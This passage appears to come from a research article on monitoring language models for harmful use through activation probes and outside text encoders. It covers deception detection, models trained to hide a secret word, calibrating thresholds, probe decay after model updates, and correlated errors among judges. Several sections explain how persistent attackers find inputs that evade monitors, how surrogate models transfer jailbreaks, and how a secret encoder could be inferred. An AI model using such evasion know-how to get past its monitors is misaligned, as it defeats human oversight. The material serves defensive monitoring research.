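| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The activations were significantly better for all four models, but the encoder, which had no access to the models, achieved 57% to 81% of the activations' improvement over base rates. Anyone who reads a story in which two characters have just quarrelled can see that some next events are more likely than others.

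The activations predicted the type of event better than base rates did for at least four events ahead, but from the second event onwards they had no reliable advantage over the embeddings. The information found only in the target's activations seems to concern the event it is about to write. The activations' information about later events is mostly already in the story.

The comparison may understate how well an outside model could predict the next event. An embedding model learns to match related texts, not to continue them, so a second language model reading the same story might do better. Randomness also limits any predictor, because the models sampled their words partly at random, and activations can't reveal the result of a random draw that hasn't happened yet.

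Here too, being able to read a plan didn't guarantee control over it. Adding OLMo's direction for events between characters raised the share of those events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. In Gemma, where the probes worked best, adding or subtracting the corresponding direction lowered the share at high strengths and often ruined the text.

Written reasoning changes the evidence available to an outsider. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak. Their model, Qwen3-8B, spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent if it decided directly, but at only 23% if it reasoned in writing first. The weights and conversations were the same in both modes, so an outside encoder would have given each conversation the same score in both.

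The two modes also differ in when a probe can find the decision. Mendi and Bent trained one version of the model to decide directly, and its decision was readable from the activations by the end of the prompt. In the version that reasons, the decision became readable only during the reasoning. A probe at the start of the reasoning would have been too early, and a probe at the end may just pick up what the model has already written. Mendi and Bent warn about this leak. A fair test would compare the probe with a text classifier given the same reasoning up to the same token.

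An outside encoder can also process any reasoning a model writes down, although that reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models now solve more problems without visible reasoning, so text is becoming a less dependable source of evidence about the target's thinking.

### Telling a lie from a mistake

Detecting deception involves both problems, because a false statement is a lie only if the model has the correct information and deliberately says something else. Suppose two models both tell a user that a medicine is safe with alcohol when it isn't. One has the right information but is following a hidden instruction to sell the medicine, and the other never learned about the interaction. A text classifier with medical knowledge can flag the statement, but it has to give both models the same score.

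Many ways of testing a deception probe would miss this difference. If the lies come from prompts that tell the model to lie, a text classifier can identify them from the prompt. If all the lies are false and all the honest statements are true, a fact-checker can sort them. In both cases, a probe on the target's activations might score almost perfectly without detecting deception, and an outside encoder might match it. A stricter test would keep the statements and visible prompts identical and vary only whether the model can give the right answer when it has no reason to lie. Any classifier of the text would then have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and any probe score above that would come from the target.

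The closest evidence comes from models trained to hide information. Karvonen and colleagues describe one that hides a particular word. One successful way to find the word is to look for concepts that are active as the model starts its reply but appear nowhere in the conversation. An outside encoder can't do this, because the word isn't in the text and the encoder never had the training that put it into the target.

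Narrowly trained models may make the job look easier than it is. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow training leaves unusual content in the activations, which stands out against an ordinary prompt. The same kinds of tool did not help with behaviour that arose without such training. A model that learned to deceive during normal training might not leave so clear a trace.

Detecting a lie about an obscure fact would also require knowing whether the model has learned the fact. Ashuach and colleagues tried to predict something close to this, and on the questions that divided the models, even probes of a model's own activations did little better than chance. Those probes used only the question. Activations recorded as a model writes a false answer may reveal more, but an outside encoder can use only the words of that answer.

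## What this means for oversight and for attack

A company that can only send prompts to a closed model and read the replies can still test an outside encoder before relying on it.

### Testing an encoder in advance

To know which requests the target will comply with, the company needs labels from the target's own behaviour. The target's responses are partly random, so the company should send each request several times. If the target refuses a request nine times in ten, a single trial will probably make that request look safe.

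The company then trains a probe on the encoder's vectors using some of the labels and keeps the rest for testing. Small test sets leave a lot of uncertainty. If the probe catches 81 of 100 harmful requests, the 95% interval for its true recall runs from about 72% to 87%. If it raises no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1%.

A word-counting classifier trained on the same labels shows how much of the encoder's performance comes from vocabulary alone. A second control compares the encoder's scores with another model's behaviour on the same prompts. If the scores predict that model's compliance as well as they predict the target's, the probe has learned which requests models in general comply with, and nothing specific to the target.

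The evidence is mixed on how much a monitor on the target's activations would add. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small recurrent probe on the activations of Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text caught 72.7%. The probe had learned from over a million labelled passages, so training may explain part of the gap. A language model had assigned those labels by reading the text, so the text contained evidence of harm that a text monitor could have found.

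*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind got a different result. It compares probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with language models that received only the text and an instruction to detect cyberattacks. The weighted average of error rates was 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text and 2.6% for the selected probe, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

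These averages don't show how well an encoder does when the target departs from the usual reading. The company should report separate results for requests that the encoder scores as harmful but the target answers, and requests that the encoder passes but the target refuses. Ordinary traffic may contain few requests of either kind. Requests that an older version of the target refused and the current version answers are a good source, because the text is the same and only the target has changed.

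Harmless inputs that resemble harmful ones need their own test too. Kramár and colleagues' examples include questions about how a famous data breach happened, and conversations that seem to build toward an attack but never reach one. The table shows the share of harmless inputs that four of their classifiers flagged.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts | Security questions | Conversations resembling attacks | Very long prompts |
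|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, text only | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 0.7% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| Linear probe with a moving average | 1.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 13.6% |
| Probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 6.0% | 9.8% | 82.1% |

On ordinary short prompts the four look almost equally good. The last one would nevertheless be useless in a service where people paste in whole code repositories. (The percentages for conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests a small sample.)

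How well a threshold works therefore depends on the harmless text used to set it. Alpman and Altun took a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms from another dataset and applied it to XSTest, where their transferred probes flagged 31% of the safe prompts and the targets' own probes flagged 27%. Setting the threshold on half of the safe XSTest prompts brought false alarms on the other half to about 5%. Any score, even a random one, would give that result, so only the recall at that threshold shows how good the detector is.

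The company also has to decide how much each kind of error matters. When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weighted the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate and 25 times as heavily as the false alarm rate on near-misses. A company whose customers are mostly security professionals would need different weights, because near-misses are ordinary traffic for those customers.

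### After an update

Test results apply only to the version of the target that was tested. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small open models, froze the probes, and updated the models in up to twelve ways. The updates included quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, and fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The table counts combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and training run.

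| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three kinds | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | 54% | 14% |

Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for probes for harmful prompts and 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that sound dangerous. AUROC again understated the loss. For harmful prompts, AUROC fell by a median of 0.024, but recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points.

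Probes retrained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost performance, which suggests that fine-tuning had moved the concept direction rather than erased the information. Duan also repaired probes without labels by running the same texts through the old and new versions of a model and fitting a map between their activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. Bakker and Louizos followed a similar procedure and found that their probes on anchor angles survived updates better than standard ones. Duan tested only two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, so the exact rates may not hold for larger ones.

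Updating the target doesn't change an outside encoder's vectors, so a probe that detects a property of the text works as well as before. But if the company fitted the probe to the target's behaviour, the update may have made the labels wrong. Duan's repair can't fix that, because the encoder hasn't changed. The company has to collect new replies and refit the probe.

A customer may not know that the developer has changed the model. One way to find out is to resend a fixed set of prompts regularly. If the target used to comply with 5% of 500 borderline requests and now complies with 10%, the count rises from about 25 to 50, an increase of three times its standard error. The customer should also keep using the same version of the encoder, since a new version would produce different vectors from those the probe was trained on, as happened with Duan's frozen probes.

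### One million conversations

Suppose a service handles one million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter has 81% recall at a 5% false-alarm rate, as Alpman and Altun's transferred probes did on XSTest. Those probes used the target's own activations, so an outside encoder might do worse. The last column uses invented figures for a stricter threshold.

| | 81% recall, 5% false alarms | 70% recall, 1% false alarms |
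|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught | 810 | 700 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 190 | 300 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 49,950 | 9,990 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.6% | 6.5% |

At the first threshold, 62 of every 63 flags are wrong. The reason is easiest to see in terms of odds:

odds that a flagged conversation is harmful = (1,000 / 999,000) × (recall / false-alarm rate)

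The filter multiplies the initial odds by 16 in the first column and by 70 in the second. Perfect recall at 5% false alarms would multiply them by only 20, so the company gains far more from reducing false alarms than from catching the last few harmful conversations. For half of the flags to be correct at 70% recall, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.07%.

Whether 1.6% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the service blocks every flagged conversation, it blocks 49,950 harmless ones along with 810 harmful ones. If people spend two minutes reviewing each flag, the review takes about 1,700 hours. The service could also send flagged conversations to a slower, better classifier. Kramár and colleagues did something similar, using the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and a language model's when the score was in between. Their combination of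 a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty was wide.

The benefit of a second stage depends on whether the two classifiers make the same mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 91% of short attack prompts when reading the text, and its false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts was 0.3%. At those rates, it would flag about 740 of the 810 harmful conversations and 150 of the 49,950 harmless ones, so 83% of the final flags would be correct. But the first filter doesn't flag harmless conversations at random. If the ones it flags are mostly near-misses, on which Flash had a false-alarm rate of 14%, Flash would flag about 7,000 of them, and fewer than 10% of the final flags would be correct. The company should measure the second classifier's false alarms on conversations that the first has flagged.

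### The selection argument

These calculations assume that harmful conversations resemble the ones in the test. There is a general argument that some of them won't:

1. The overseer measures agreement between the encoder and the target on ordinary inputs.
2. On some other inputs they differ, and these include harmful requests that the encoder scores as harmless but the target understands and answers.
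3. People who want to avoid detection look for such inputs.
4. So these inputs are more common among real harmful requests than in the test, and the measured agreement overstates the protection.

Suppose an encoder misses 10% of harmful requests in testing. In real use, 800 of the 1,000 harmful conversations come from people who don't try to hide, and the encoder misses 80 of those. The other 200 come from persistent people who get past it half the time, so it misses another 100. Recall falls from 90% to 82%. That drop is more serious than it may sound because more than half of the misses now come from the people who tried hardest.

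In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the selected probe missed 8.6% of plain attack prompts and 42.5% of prompts adapted to avoid detection. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text reader, also missed 8.6% of the plain prompts but only 20.7% of the adapted ones. Testing on plain prompts alone would therefore not have shown which was better at detecting adapted ones. Another probe missed 4% of the adapted prompts, but it also flagged 44% of very long harmless prompts and 70% of the harmless conversations that resembled attacks.

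A filter can still be useful despite this argument, because many people who ask for something harmful don't disguise it. For their requests, the measured recall is a fair estimate. The second premise also requires a request that is obscure to the encoder but clear to the target, and a disguise can confuse the target too or make its answer less useful. This protection weakens as the target becomes more capable relative to the encoder, because a capable model can understand wording that a small encoder can't.

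### Several encoders, secrecy and limited tries

One reply is to use several encoders, so that a request has to get past all of them. If two encoders each miss 20% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, both miss only 4%. With a correlation ρ between their errors, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the miss rate of each. A correlation of 0.2 gives 7%, and one of 0.56 gives 13%.

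Both correlations are realistic for language models that act as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and compared their errors. Ten judges, made from five open models with two styles of prompt, had an average error correlation of 0.206. The number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average is

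n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. That figure describes the precision of an average and doesn't predict how often a majority vote is right.

Nobody has made this measurement for embedding models that score harm, but there is some reason to doubt that a different kind of model would make different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of judge, at grading text against a set of criteria, and found that the two kinds made correlated errors. Part of the correlation may come from the human grades, since people also disagree about borderline cases.

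A second encoder still helps, because it cuts the miss rate from 20% to 13%. But if a flag from either encoder is enough, false alarms can nearly double, which is hard to tolerate across one million conversations. The selection argument also applies to the correlation, because the overseer measures it on ordinary inputs while a persistent attacker looks for inputs that all the encoders miss. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors concentrate in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority vote becomes less reliable.

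The company could also keep its encoder secret. This makes a direct search harder, but many companies choose from a few popular embedding models, and an attacker can learn something about the encoder from what the service blocks. If the company's stored vectors leak, a thief can translate them into a known encoder's space. Secrecy also hinders oversight, because outside researchers can't test a filter they know nothing about.

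Limits on repeated tries are more promising, since every failed attempt leaves a record. Suppose the service closes an account after three flags. If the filter has an 81% chance of catching each harmful request, a person gets an average of 0.7 past it before losing the account. If the person has found wording that works half the time, the average rises to 3.

False alarms limit how strict this rule can be. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an ordinary user with 20 conversations has a 64% chance of at least one flag, which rules out closing accounts after a single flag. The chance of three or more flags is 7.5% at that rate and 0.1% at a 1% rate. These figures assume that false alarms are independent, but in practice they are not, and a security researcher may trigger one every day. People can also open new accounts, and the limit doesn't apply to models they run themselves.

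### Why an attacker needs less similarity

The same surrogate can be good enough for an attacker and too unreliable for an overseer. Suppose that only one in ten of the inputs that mislead a surrogate also mislead the target, which an overseer would consider a poor match. An attacker with 30 inputs that mislead the surrogate has a 96% chance that at least one works on the target, if each succeeds or fails independently. An overseer whose encoder is right about the target nine times in ten is wrong about one request in ten and doesn't know which requests those are.

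The attacker can also check the result by reading the target's reply. The overseer isn't alerted when an encoder misses a harmful conversation. But an attacker with no training in chemistry, for example, may be unable to tell whether the target's instructions would work, and every check on the live service risks being flagged. The overseer can also look for patterns across all of a user's conversations and rescan old ones when it gets a better detector.

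Image classifiers show how separately trained models can develop the same weaknesses. By the mid-2010s, researchers knew that tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it, and the same changed picture often fooled other classifiers. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attributed this to "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the right label in ordinary pictures but that a small change can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but classifiers trained for accuracy learn them because they improve predictions.

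To test this, they altered each training picture slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looked completely mislabelled. Yet when they chose the new classes at random, a new classifier trained on this set correctly labelled 63% of unaltered test pictures. When they instead gave every picture from a given class the same new class, so that the visible content pointed to the wrong answer, accuracy was still 44%. Guessing would give 10%, so the invisible patterns carried information about the classes.

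Ilyas and colleagues then trained five network designs on the second version of the altered set. The designs that learned most from it also most often misclassified pictures altered to fool the original classifier. This supports the idea that errors transfer because models learn the same fragile patterns from the same kind of data, though Ilyas and colleagues note that there may be other causes.

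*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that attacks generally transfer better between open language models whose representations are more similar. A surrogate whose representations are closer to the target's can therefore be more useful to an attacker as well as to an overseer. The two may not benefit equally, because rough similarity may be enough for an attacker, while an overseer needs the models to agree on unusual requests, where agreement is weakest.

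### When similarity is a drawback

Similarity can also work against the overseer without any attacker. In the earlier example, the target misread 100 of 2,000 requests. If the encoder makes the same error on 60 of them, it correctly shows how the target read those 60, but as a safety check it catches only the other 40. A more similar encoder would share more of the target's errors and catch fewer of them. An overseer therefore needs an encoder that shares those errors to learn how the target represents harm, but one that doesn't share them as a backup for when the target fails.

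Experiments with language models as judges show what can go wrong when an outside monitor is meant to do both jobs, as some are. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. It measured how similar each pair was from their answers to multiple-choice versions of the same questions, counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models also tend to be more similar to a good judge, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after correcting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

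Shared errors can produce this bias even when the judge has no preference for a particular style. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer correct. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family, and underrated more accurate ones. A harm detector that shares the target's blind spots would likewise make the target look safer than it is.

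Choosing an encoder from a different developer may help only a little. In Kim and colleagues' larger dataset, when two models were both wrong, sharing a developer raised the rate at which they chose the same wrong answer by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. Hossain and colleagues found that sharing a developer made almost no difference among leading models, whose errors correlated at 0.42 across developers and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

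A difference in capability mattered more. The errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open models to six leading ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. On a general test, this raised majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but three of the leading models alone reached 93.3%. On a safety dataset, where the leading models were only slightly more accurate than the open ones, the mixed group did best, scoring 71.3% compared with 67.3% for the six leading models. So a weaker encoder can be a useful backup if it isn't much worse at the task.
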